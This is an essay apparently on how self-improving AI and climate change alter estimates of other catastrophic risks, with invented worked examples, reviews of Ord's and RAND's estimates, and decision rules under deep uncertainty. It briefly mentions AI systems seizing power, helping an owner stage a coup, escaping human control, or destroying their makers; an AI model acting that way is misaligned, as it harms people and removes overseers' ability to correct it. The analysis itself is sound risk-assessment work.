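One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That example supports the claim that damage can spread worldwide, but the recovery counts against the damage being permanent, so the argument is more convincing for a global catastrophe than for an existential one.

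Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to develop better monitoring and simulations. That is fair, but until these exist, the theory is hard to test because almost any bad news about AI could count as evidence for it.

The accumulative view is useful here because it applies even without self-improving AI. Existing systems can make fakes and help with cyberattacks. Self-improvement could make the accumulation harder to stop by shortening the time between disruptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society starts with 100 points of resilience, each disruption removes 20, and its institutions restore 10 a year. A disruption every two years does no lasting damage. If one comes every year, the society loses a net 10 points a year and has none left after a decade.

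### What depends on self-improvement

Much of the evidence on biology and cyberattacks concerns models that people built with limited help from AI, so it doesn't measure what self-improvement adds. The effects of those models would continue even if developers stopped automating their research.

Even a century of progress in a decade does not strictly depend on self-improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario assumes that AI matches human researchers but has no software feedback loop. With the loop, they estimate that AI research effort would grow 25-fold a year instead of fivefold. If they are right, self-improvement would speed up a change that was already very fast. Their critics could accept the feedback loop and still doubt that a century of progress would fit in a decade, since better software would not remove the need for experiments.

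Self-improvement could still account for much of the total effect if it is how AI comes to match human researchers in the first place. For example, if automated research moved that date from 2045 to 2030, everything that follows would also come sooner, and governments would lose 15 years to prepare.

Self-improvement therefore most affects how early and how fast AI advances, and how large a lead one developer could gain. These effects matter most for the concentration of power and for institutions that need years to change, and less for the risk from a beginner using a chatbot in a laboratory. They all depend on whether the feedback loop is strong enough to speed up progress, which is still in doubt.

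### Whether safe AI would solve the other problems

Some people who expect superintelligence think making AI safe is the only problem that really matters, because an unsafe AI would take over and make the other risks irrelevant, while we could use a safe one to solve everything else. On this view, work on pandemics or nuclear war can mostly wait.

Waiting makes sense for some problems. If AI will soon search for new drugs much faster than people can, a slow search today may add little. Success on one problem could also help with others, since leaders with better advice should make fewer mistakes of every kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that richer societies tend to spend more on safety and fight fewer wars, so wealth created by AI might reduce risks that nobody had used AI to address.

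But the argument depends on the benefits coming first. AI good enough to help design a weapon could arrive before AI good enough to defend against it. The defence may also need equipment that takes years to install, such as ventilation or ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a rapid burst of new technology to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, even though they think AI could eventually make the world much safer.

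It also assumes that people share the benefits and use them. If only a few companies or governments have the best AI, everyone else depends on their goodwill. Officials may reject good advice because it is unwelcome, or because their rules forbid using the system that gave it. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best models available to the public.

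"Safe" can also mean different things. An AI that reliably does what its owner wants is safe for the owner, but it would also be well suited to helping the owner stage a coup. To reduce that danger, it would have to refuse some orders, and people would have to agree beforehand on which ones.

The claim is therefore strongest for problems that people face together and don't know how to solve, such as a new disease, and weaker for conflicts in which each side would use AI against the other. Some of those conflicts are easier to settle before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a country with a 20 percent chance of gaining all the power that superintelligence brings. It might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent share, and its rival might accept a guaranteed share equal to its own chance of winning. Once either country has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

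## Recalculating the other risks

Analysts usually estimate one risk at a time. To revise a set of estimates to account for climate change and self-improving AI, they can describe a few possible futures, estimate every risk within each one, and average the results, weighted by how likely each future is. All the estimates have to refer to the same outcome over the same period. Analysts can't add a 3 percent chance of a nuclear explosion this decade to a 3 percent chance of a civilisation-ending pandemic this century.

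### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the outcome is a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity within 50 years, and the possible causes are nuclear war, a pandemic, or people losing control of AI. There are four scenarios, which differ in whether AI self-improvement runs away and whether the planet warms by 2°C or 3°C. The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover everything the analyst thinks possible.

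| | Slower AI, 2°C | Slower AI, 3°C | Runaway AI, 2°C | Runaway AI, 3°C | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the scenario | 40% | 30% | 24% | 6% | |
| Nuclear war | 2% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 3.0% |
| Pandemic | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3% | 3.1% |
| Loss of control of AI | 1% | 1% | 5% | 8% | 2.4% |
| At least one of the three | 5.9% | 7.8% | 10.6% | 16.1% | 8.2% |

An analyst who ignored both meta-risks would use the first column, where pandemics rank well ahead of war. In the weighted averages, the two are nearly equal. The pandemic figure barely changes because AI's help with vaccines offsets the effect of warming. The risk of losing control of AI more than doubles.

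The scenario weights need as much thought as the risks. In the table, runaway AI has a 30 percent chance and 3°C of warming has a 36 percent chance, so if the two were independent, the chance of both would be 10.8 percent. The table lists only 6 percent for that combination, on the assumption that fast AI progress would make clean energy cheaper.

To get the total, the analyst calculates the chance of at least one disaster in each scenario and then averages the results. Adding the three averages would give 8.5 percent, which is too high because a future with both a war and a pandemic would be counted twice. The columns already include the effects of climate change through war and disease, so climate change would need a separate entry only for deaths it could cause directly on this scale.

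Recalculating a risk does not always raise the estimate. If a forecaster's 3 percent for nuclear war already allowed for warming and AI, then it is a weighted average across scenarios, and the estimates for the separate scenarios must still average to 3 percent. Raising it to allow for AI would count AI twice. Before changing an estimate, the analyst therefore has to find out what the forecaster assumed about warming and AI.

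### Where the numbers come from

**Expert elicitation** means asking specialists for probabilities under set rules, as Mach's panel did for climate and civil war. It works even when data are thin, but the specialists may all have learned from the same few sources. Checking whether an expert's probabilities are consistent catches some mistakes, though consistent figures may still be wrong. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a war at 5 percent overall, 4 percent without runaway AI and 10 percent with it, and gives runaway AI a 30 percent chance. The last three figures imply an overall chance of 5.8 percent, so at least one of the four is wrong.

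With **conditional forecasts**, forecasters estimate the numbers in the columns directly. They estimate the chance of a war by 2040 if AI systems take over AI research by 2030, and again if they don't. Only one of the two conditions will come true, so nobody can score the other forecast. Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to score anyway. Estimates of 1 percent and 2 percent imply an average of one and two disasters in 100 independent cases, a difference too small to detect from a single run of events. The condition may also be evidence of something else that affects the risk, such as rivalry between states, which could both speed up AI research and lead to war.

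**Event trees** start from one event and split wherever things could go more than one way. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) divides the risk from superintelligent AI this century into two such steps, the chance that somebody builds it and the chance that an existential catastrophe follows. Chin uses similar "risk pathway models" to find the points where someone could interrupt a particular scenario. A tree leaves out any branch its author didn't think of, in effect giving it a probability of zero. Trees are also poorly suited to loops, such as an epidemic that weakens a government and so makes the next epidemic worse.

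**Bayesian networks** handle many causes at once. Each factor is a point on a diagram, with arrows from the factors that affect it and a table of its probabilities for every combination of those factors. The tables grow quickly as causes are added. If each of the risks on Pamlin and Armstrong's map of twelve depended on whether the other eleven had happened, each would need 2,048 probabilities, and nobody could estimate most of them. The standard form also doesn't allow loops, though analysts can avoid this problem by drawing a separate copy of every factor for each decade.

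An analyst can also misread a network by treating observing a variable as the same as changing it. In the worked example, warming stays at 2°C in 64 percent of futures, and runaway AI occurs in 37.5 percent of those. Selecting only these cooler futures gives a total risk of 7.7 percent. But runaway AI is more common in them because it helped to keep warming down. Cutting emissions would leave the chance of runaway AI at 30 percent, which gives a total risk of 7.3 percent. Preventing the extra degree of warming therefore lowers the total risk by 0.9 points, not the roughly half a point calculated by selecting the cooler futures.

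An analyst would combine these tools, perhaps using a network to decide what depends on what and then asking experts for the few numbers that matter most. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, use "integrated assessment" to mean an analysis that joins several lines of research, usually to answer a practical question.

### State risks and step risks

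The table treats 50 years as a single block, which hides timing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks helps here. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in a forum's reference pages, explains that a state risk comes from being in some condition and grows with the time spent there, while a step risk comes from moving to a new condition. The danger from asteroids is a state risk, because if nobody deflects them, one is more likely to hit by 2030 than by 2029. The arrival of AI far more capable than people would be a step risk.

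Suppose that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other existing dangers add up to a 0.1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe every year. The chance of getting through a century is 0.999^100, or 90.5 percent, so the state risk totals 9.5 percent. Now suppose that an AI transition in year 10 would end all of these dangers. The state risk would then build up for only ten years, to 1.0 percent, but people would also have to survive the transition. If s is the step risk, the total over the century is:

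1 − 0.999^10 × (1 − s)

The total is 9.5 percent when the step risk, s, is about 8.6 percent. If the step risk is 5 percent, the total falls to 5.9 percent, so the transition makes the century safer. The total rises to 15.8 percent if the step risk is 15 percent.

Delaying the transition by 20 years raises the total state risk to 3.0 percent over 30 years, about two points more than before. The delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the step risk by about two points, for example from 10 percent to 8.

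Suppose the step risk starts at 10 percent and safety research cuts it by a twentieth each year, while each year of waiting adds a tenth of a percentage point of state risk. The first year of waiting lowers the total risk because it removes half a point of step risk. Each further year removes less. After about three decades, a year of waiting removes only a tenth of a point, and any longer delay does more harm than good. If nobody does the research, even one year of delay adds state risk without reducing step risk.

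Bostrom suggested that the danger from superintelligence should lead people to delay or rethink progress in AI. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, accepted that progress raises problems nobody can solve yet, but replied that it is rational to expect solutions to some of them. That may well be true of AI safety, but a solution could still come too late, for example in year 15 when the transition happens in year 10.

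Bostrom also judged the state risk of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes on his book. The notes include an objection by Kenzi Amodei based on the "Great Filter", the idea that something must stop nearly all planets from producing a civilisation visible from far away. If that obstacle still lies ahead of humanity, the yearly danger may be much greater than the known threats suggest. AI is a poor candidate for the obstacle, because an AI that destroyed its makers might spread through space and be visible itself. With a state risk of 0.5 percent a year, a 20-year delay would add about nine percentage points of risk, and few safety programmes could reliably offset that.

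Another reason for speed, given in the notes, is that most people alive today will die within a century, and advanced technology might save some of them. Someone who cares only about people who already exist might therefore accept a higher step risk than someone who also counts future generations.

### Changing the assumptions

The 8.6 percent limit depends on AI causing no trouble before the transition and ending all the other dangers afterwards. The table shows the limit under different assumptions. Each row compares a transition in year 10 with a century of no transition and a steady risk of 0.1 percent a year.

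| Assumption | State risk over the century | Highest acceptable step risk | State risk added by a 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transition ends the state risk | 1.0% | 8.6% | 2.0 points |
| AI doubles the state risk until the transition, which ends it | 2.0% | 7.7% | 3.8 points |
| The transition halves the state risk | 5.4% | 4.4% | 0.9 points |
| The transition leaves the state risk unchanged | 9.5% | 0% | 0 points |

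If AI doubles the state risk before the transition, perhaps by helping people make weapons, then delaying the transition after the dangerous systems exist would add a lot of risk. If developers paused before building those systems, the world would spend the extra 20 years at the old risk of 0.1 percent a year, and the delay would again add about two percentage points.

If AI never ends the state risk, the step risk simply adds to it, and any delay that reduces the step risk lowers the total. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could bring unprecedented tools for cooperation and competent government, which might end some state risks. But they also expect new destructive technologies, which could replace the old dangers with others.

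The highest acceptable step risk also depends on the risk of going without the transition. Suppose that AI has already doubled the yearly risk to 0.2 percent and that it stays there unless the transition happens. A century without the transition would then carry a risk of 18.1 percent, and the highest acceptable step risk would be 16.5 percent instead of 7.7 percent. People who have let AI raise the yearly risk could therefore end up with a stronger reason to go ahead with the transition.

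Treating the transition as a single step may also be wrong. If companies released 20 generations of dangerous systems, each with a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would come to 9.5 percent, just like a century of state risk.

### Does early AI make climate work less urgent?

People who expect advanced AI soon might argue that work on emissions can wait if AI will either solve climate change or cause a catastrophe before most of the warming arrives. The timing example seems to support this claim, because climate change is a state risk that grows worse each year as carbon dioxide accumulates in the air.

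How much the prospect of advanced AI should lower the value of work on other risks depends on how sure people are that AI will make that work unnecessary or pointless. Suppose a programme to cut emissions does most of its good more than 30 years from now, and advanced AI has a 60 percent chance of arriving before then. If it arrives, it has a 40 percent chance of solving the climate problem without the programme and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that makes the programme pointless. The chance that the programme is wasted is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent, so it keeps 70 percent of its expected value. For the programme to lose nine-tenths of its expected value, the chance that AI arrives in time and the chance that it then makes the programme unnecessary or pointless would both have to be about 95 percent.

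AI may come late. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites a 2014 survey in which the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that by 2040 a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Progress since then is a reason to expect it sooner, but the date remains very uncertain. Even if AI comes early, it may not help. Removing carbon dioxide takes machines, energy and money however good the design is, and better solar panels will not restore an ice sheet that has passed its threshold.

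Another reply is that warming may weaken the governments that have to handle AI. Suppose the transition comes in year 40 with a step risk of 10 percent, and strain from a hotter climate would raise this by a twentieth, to 10.5 percent. Preventing that strain would reduce existential risk by half a percentage point, five times Ord's estimate of the direct risk from climate change, though the increase of a twentieth is again only a guess.

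This reply is weakest if AI comes early. At the present rate, the planet will warm by about 0.3°C in the next ten years, and cutting emissions now would prevent only a small part of that. Grain reserves and better disaster relief could still protect governments within a decade. So people who expect AI very soon have some reason to prefer adaptation to emission cuts, but those who think it could take 40 years have much less reason to put off either.

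### Ord's estimates from 2020

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* of existential risk over the next 100 years are more than six years old, but they are still a useful test case because they cover many dangers in one table.

| Source of existential risk | Ord's 2020 estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 |
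| Other dangers of human origin, such as permanent tyranny and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord said that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum writer called MichaelA found that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. In the table, AI is 100 times as dangerous as climate change, but even within that margin, the ratio could be as low as 11 or as high as 900 if the two figures were off in opposite directions.

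The table doesn't show whether its numbers include interactions between risks. Each catastrophe has to go in one row, though some could fit in several. MichaelA lists five kinds of AI catastrophe that the AI row might include, from a system that seizes power to one that upsets the nuclear balance as a side effect of its normal work, and could not tell which of them Ord meant. A nuclear war that began because of AI could go in the AI row or the nuclear row. If a hotter climate distracted governments and they lost control of AI, the catastrophe would presumably count under AI.

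If Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is an overall estimate for the world as he expected it to be, it already includes whatever warming contributes to AI risk. His 1 in 1,000 for climate change doesn't measure how much safer people would be without warming, so he made a separate guess for climate change as a risk factor.

The ratio of 100 is also not enough to decide what to work on. MichaelA notes that the estimates cover the size of each danger but leave out how much extra effort would achieve and how many people are already working on it. Better government decision-making, one of the broad approaches he discusses, might do more good than its absence from the table suggests, since it could help with several of the listed risks at once.

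### RAND's assessment for the US government

In 2022 Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote the resulting RAND report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, at the request of the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

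Willis and colleagues conclude that human activities have been raising global catastrophic risk and will probably raise it further over the next decade. They expect the risk from supervolcanoes to stay the same and the risk from asteroids to stay the same or fall. They list AI risk as increasing in their table of trends, but write in the text that the uncertainties are too large to judge the change with any confidence.

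They give probabilities only where they think the evidence allows it. A supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000 years, and they put the chance of more than 4°C of warming below 1 percent. They report estimates for nuclear war in the 21st century that range from "negligible" to over 80 percent, and they offer no figure for AI. They argue that the evidence for many of these risks is too thin, that asking experts would not fix this for very new dangers, and that putting such different processes on one scale would obscure more than it clarified. Instead they ask the same questions about each risk and trace how a disaster could unfold, which also helps planners see where to intervene.

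That is a defensible choice, but it rules out the weighted averages that a recalculation needs. A bigger problem is that Willis and colleagues limited the individual assessments to direct effects, while acknowledging that indirect effects matter too. Their chapter on AI argues that AI has no physical force of its own and is dangerous mainly because it amplifies other risks, "like pouring gas on a fire". Leaving out indirect effects would therefore leave out most of the subject, and the chapter discusses them anyway.

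The final chapter does list interactions as one of four factors that drive all six risks. A severe pandemic, for example, could make war more likely and leave countries less able to deflect an asteroid. The shock from a very large impact might set off a supervolcano. Willis and colleagues describe these links without numbers, so a reader can't tell the strong ones from the far-fetched ones.

They found little research connecting AI to other catastrophic risks. Their main database search, in September 2023, found 625 papers on assessing catastrophic risks. Of these, 92 matched search terms for AI, but only ten matched terms for both AI and nuclear war, and only six matched terms for both AI and pandemics. Because these figures only count search matches, some of the papers may hardly discuss the connection.

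Even without reliable probabilities, analysts could have estimated the proportion by which AI changes each risk. Two people who disagree widely about the chance of nuclear war might still agree that AI raises it by about half. One would then revise an estimate of 2 percent to 3 percent, and the other would revise 20 percent to 30 percent.

### What newer forecasts leave out

Recent work pays more attention to how AI's capabilities interact with institutions and infrastructure. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) treats the risks of AI as systemic, arising from these interactions. It also points out that private companies play a much larger part in AI than they did in the early development of nuclear weapons, which makes AI harder to regulate.

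The newest forecasts mostly concern how likely the scenarios are. The August 2025 METR study and Jack Clark's forecast, for example, address whether AI progress will speed up, but not how likely war or a pandemic would be if it does. The World Economic Forum's latest survey asked which risks would trigger others, but not how much more likely those others would become. Mach's panel estimated how 2°C and 4°C of warming would affect the risk of conflict, but only within countries.

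The missing numbers could matter more than the disagreement over timing. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic war is 3 percent without a speed-up in AI and 6 percent with one. In the METR study, experts put the chance of a speed-up at 20 percent and superforecasters put it at 8 percent. The overall chance of war would then differ only slightly, at 3.6 percent using the experts' forecast and 3.2 percent using the superforecasters'. But if a speed-up made war five times as likely instead of twice, the overall chance using the experts' forecast would rise to 5.4 percent.

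## Deciding when the consequences are unclear

Governments have to make decisions about emissions and AI research before anyone can supply the missing numbers, and the numbers they already have may come from a faulty analysis. When a study puts a disaster at one in a million, that is the chance of the disaster if the study's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full chance as:

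P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose the argument is 99 percent likely to be sound, and the disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The first term is then 0.000001 × 0.99, or about one in a million, and the second is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The overall chance is therefore about one in 10,000, a hundred times the study's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

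The correction matters most for tiny estimates. If the study had put the probability of the disaster at 10 percent, the same numbers would lower the estimate to 9.9 percent. A flaw can make an estimate too high or too low, but an estimate of one in a million can fall by no more than one in a million.

### How analyses go wrong

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation, model and theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using an incomplete theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay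 heats the Earth.

When a paper reports a very small probability, the chance that the paper is seriously flawed can be much larger than that probability. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers never get retracted, so the true error rate is probably higher.

Particle physics is an extreme case. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 in a talk at Oxford. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of a flaw in the argument would be more than 10^31 times as large. Such flaws do occur. An American accelerator had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case relied too much on the Earth's survival so far. People can only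 observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The risk was still extremely low after they corrected for this.

A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the overall risk. If two arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in 10,000, and the overall risk in the example falls to about two in a million. This holds only if the arguments are independent, unlike two papers on AI progress that use the same data.

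One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two worries cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If a study's estimate is one in a billion and their method would raise it to one in a million, then even with a 90 percent chance that the method is wrong, the estimate should still rise to about one in 10 million.

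For warming, the formula applies best to a Venus-like runaway, because most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the existing calculations are flawed. The formula makes little difference to Eth and Davidson's estimate for a software intelligence explosion, which is 30 to 60 percent. That case involves deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

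### Expected value and the dismal theorem

The most familiar decision rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected value, the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. The rule requires a probability and a value for every outcome that matters, including the worst.

Fat tails make expected harm hard to calculate. A probability distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get more extreme. Suppose a disaster that does 1 unit of harm has a 10 percent chance, for an expected harm of 0.1. If each tenfold increase in harm makes the disaster 100 times less likely, the larger disasters add 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and the total approaches about 0.11. If each tenfold increase makes it only five times less likely, they add 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on, and the total keeps growing without limit.

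Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that fat tails are hard to avoid. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, but scientists have to estimate its width from limited data. The true width might be larger than they think, and allowing for this gives the forecast fatter tails than any single bell curve. More data shrinks the tails, but they stay fatter than a bell curve's.

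Weitzman combined these tails with the assumption that a loss hurts more the poorer people already are. Under his "dismal theorem", the amount people today would give up to provide one more unit of future consumption grows without limit as they place more value on avoiding the end of civilisation.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a floor below which consumption cannot fall without ending civilisation. A reasonable floor is 1 percent of today's consumption, or 0.1 percent if civilisation is valued more highly. Under his assumptions, an extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much at the first floor as it is today, and a million times as much at the second. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance of falling to the floor and consumption otherwise stays as it is. Ignoring any discount for time, an extra dollar in the future is worth about $2 today with the first floor and about $101 with the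 second, so the advice depends heavily on a number that nobody knows.

For warming, Weitzman concluded from this that governments should think of climate policy mainly as insurance against catastrophe. To illustrate the tail, he gave a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, if governments strengthened their policies only gradually. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", and they now look too high, since climate sensitivities above 10°C do not fit the record of past climates.

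William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version in which the probability of a very low level of consumption c is proportional to c^k, and α measures how strongly people dislike risk. Expected welfare is finite if

α < k + 2

With α at 2.5 and k at 1.5, expected welfare is finite. With α at 3.5 and k at 1, it is not. So a fat tail alone is not enough. (Weitzman's own tail is fatter, because he applies it to the logarithm of consumption.)

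Nordhaus also found the implied preferences absurd, because if zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely it is to hit. Societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He argued that the climate record puts an upper limit on climate sensitivity, and that past economic disasters do not show tails fat enough for the theorem to apply.

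Weitzman had anticipated part of this reply. Capping the losses removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on the size of the cap. As the philosopher Corey Dethier argues, the two economists disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in political decisions.

Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the theorem contains no policies. An enormous expected loss gives a government reason to act only if some policy would reduce it. If no defence could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect how much people spend on defence. The objection is even stronger for self-improving AI, because going ahead and holding back may both have fat tails. If both expected losses are infinite, subtracting one from the other does not show which choice is better.

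With finite numbers, the rule can compare AI policies, but the result depends on a disputed probability. Suppose rapid self-improvement brings 20 units of benefit if it goes well and 1,000 units of harm if it ends in catastrophe. Going ahead then has a positive expected value only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 2 percent. Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10 percent, while RAND's researchers offered no figure.

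### The precautionary principle

In 1992, governments at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle. Under Principle 15 of their declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

This version removes an excuse for delay but does not require any particular action. For warming, governments should not wait to know the exact threshold of the Amazon or the Atlantic circulation before cutting emissions. Principle 15 does not cover AI, but by analogy, governments would not need proof that research returns exceed 1 before making companies report how much of their research AI does. The term "cost-effective" is the weak point, because judging whether a measure is worth its cost requires some idea of how much harm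 it would prevent.

Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until somebody shows it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that they forbid every choice, because inaction has risks too. A ban on a new drug may prevent side effects while leaving patients to die of the disease.

Sunstein therefore proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes. When regulators cannot assign a catastrophe a reliable probability, they may give special weight to preventing it, while still considering the costs and new risks of prevention. In the hardest cases, they may use "maximin", which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

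For warming, the narrower principle supports paying extra to avoid the highest temperatures. For AI, it supports strict control of systems that could do their own research, provided there is a credible way for them to cause a catastrophe. Without that condition, anyone could block a technology by describing a terrible enough outcome. Maximin also ignores how likely the worst outcome is, so it can lead a government to give up large, certain benefits to avoid something that will almost certainly never happen.

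### When holding back is dangerous too

Maximin gives no guidance if both options could end in catastrophe. Rapid AI progress might lead to loss of control, while slower progress might leave people without a vaccine for an engineered virus. If either could kill most of humanity, the two worst outcomes are equally bad.

When the consequences are unclear, somebody has to compare probabilities, however rough. Suppose a two-year pause in AI research would delay a system that could halve the death toll of a pandemic. If such a pandemic has a 1 percent chance of starting in any year and would otherwise kill 50 million people, the pause would lead to about 500,000 more expected deaths (2 percent of 25 million). Suppose the pause would also lower the chance of an AI disaster that would kill a billion people from 2 percent to 1.9 percent. That would prevent a million expected deaths, so the pause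 would be worth it. If it lowered the chance by less than 0.05 percentage points, it would do more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but they show how small a change in the AI risk could determine whether a pause is justified.

A better response is often to look for an option that avoids the conflict. A government could pause the automation of AI research while exempting systems that only design vaccines. In the example, the exemption would save the 500,000 lives and keep most of the safety benefit. The exemption fails if the vaccine work needs the same general-purpose systems the pause is meant to stop.

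Climate policy has a similar conflict over stratospheric aerosol injection. Starting it risks termination shock, while refusing it leaves people exposed to whatever warming it would have prevented. If a treaty only required governments to "be cautious", they would not know which of the two to avoid. A small research programme might improve the estimates without committing anyone to decades of injections, but it might also make governments less willing to cut emissions.

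### Robust decision making

Under deep uncertainty, a government can look for a policy that does tolerably well across many possible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed this approach, robust decision making, in the early 2000s. Analysts propose a policy, test it with computer models in hundreds or thousands of futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They change the policy to deal with those failures and repeat the test. No one has to agree beforehand on how likely each future is.

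A common measure is regret, the gap between what a policy achieves in some future and what the best available policy would have achieved in that future. The table gives invented scores, from 0 to 100, for three AI policies in three futures.

| Policy | Self-improvement levels off | It runs away but people keep control | It runs away and control is hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 90 | 95 | 10 | 50 |
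| Long halt | 50 | 55 | 60 | 40 |
| Close monitoring, with a slowdown if the feedback strengthens | 85 | 80 | 50 | 15 |

Monitoring is not the best policy in any of the three futures, but it is never more than 15 points behind the best. If the first two futures are equally likely, having no limits gives the best average only when the third future has less than a 20 percent chance, and a long halt does so only when that chance is above 75 percent. Two people who put that chance at 25 and 70 percent can therefore support the same policy.

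The result depends on the scores. If self-amplification begins before anyone notices, monitoring comes too late and might score only 10 in the third future. Its largest regret then rises to 50, and the long halt's is the lowest. Analysts may also leave out the future that actually happens, or a policy better than any they tested.

A robust plan for warming combines emission cuts with adaptation and forest protection. Emission cuts reduce the damage whether climate sensitivity is 2.5 or 4.5°C. Better flood defences and grain reserves help even if other countries keep polluting. Robust decision making is easier to apply to the climate than to AI, because climate models give a reasonable idea of how physical conditions differ between futures. For AI, analysts would have to invent much of the model.

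### Keeping options open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that avoiding a step that cannot be undone has a value of its own when people expect to learn something useful later. Economists call this option value.

Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a new AI model, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can then copy the model, and the company cannot take it back. There is a 95 percent chance that the model is safe and brings 10 units of benefit, and a 5 percent chance that it causes a loss of 100 units. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5.

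The company could instead wait a year and test the model. The delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 9. A perfect test would stop every dangerous release, which raises the expected value to 0.95 × 9, or 8.55. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, the expected value is 6.05, and waiting is still better than releasing now. If it catches none, the expected value falls to 3.55, and waiting is worse. In this example, the test has to catch about a fifth of dangerous models to justify the delay.

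The same rule favours delay for a risky AI release and early action on emissions. A company that holds back a model can usually release it later, but a country that keeps burning coal while it waits for better science adds carbon that will stay in the air, and may push an ice sheet past its threshold. Early climate action has irreversible costs too, such as money spent on power plants that turn out to be the wrong kind, but people can replace a power plant sooner than an ice sheet can regrow.

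Holding back does not always keep options open. If careful companies pause while less careful ones continue, the careful ones may lose influence over what happens next. A government may also learn that a technology is dangerous only after so many businesses depend on it that no one is willing to stop. An option is useful only if the information arrives while someone can still act on it.

### Writing scenarios when there are no data

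All of these rules assume that people can at least describe what might happen. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. With advanced AI, people may not be able to list all the possible events.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides harmful events into those that have happened, those people have only imagined and those nobody has imagined. It proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible disasters and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them and commission the next story.

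The United States already does something similar for terrorism insurance. In one exercise, officials asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. Nothing like it had ever happened, but insurers could work out which buildings and businesses they covered in the affected area.

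Suppose a scenario describes an AI-assisted attack that could happen once in 200 years and would cost $40 billion, an expected loss of $200 million a year. If analysts without a scenario team had only a 30 percent chance of thinking of the attack, they would on average count $60 million of that and miss the other $140 million.

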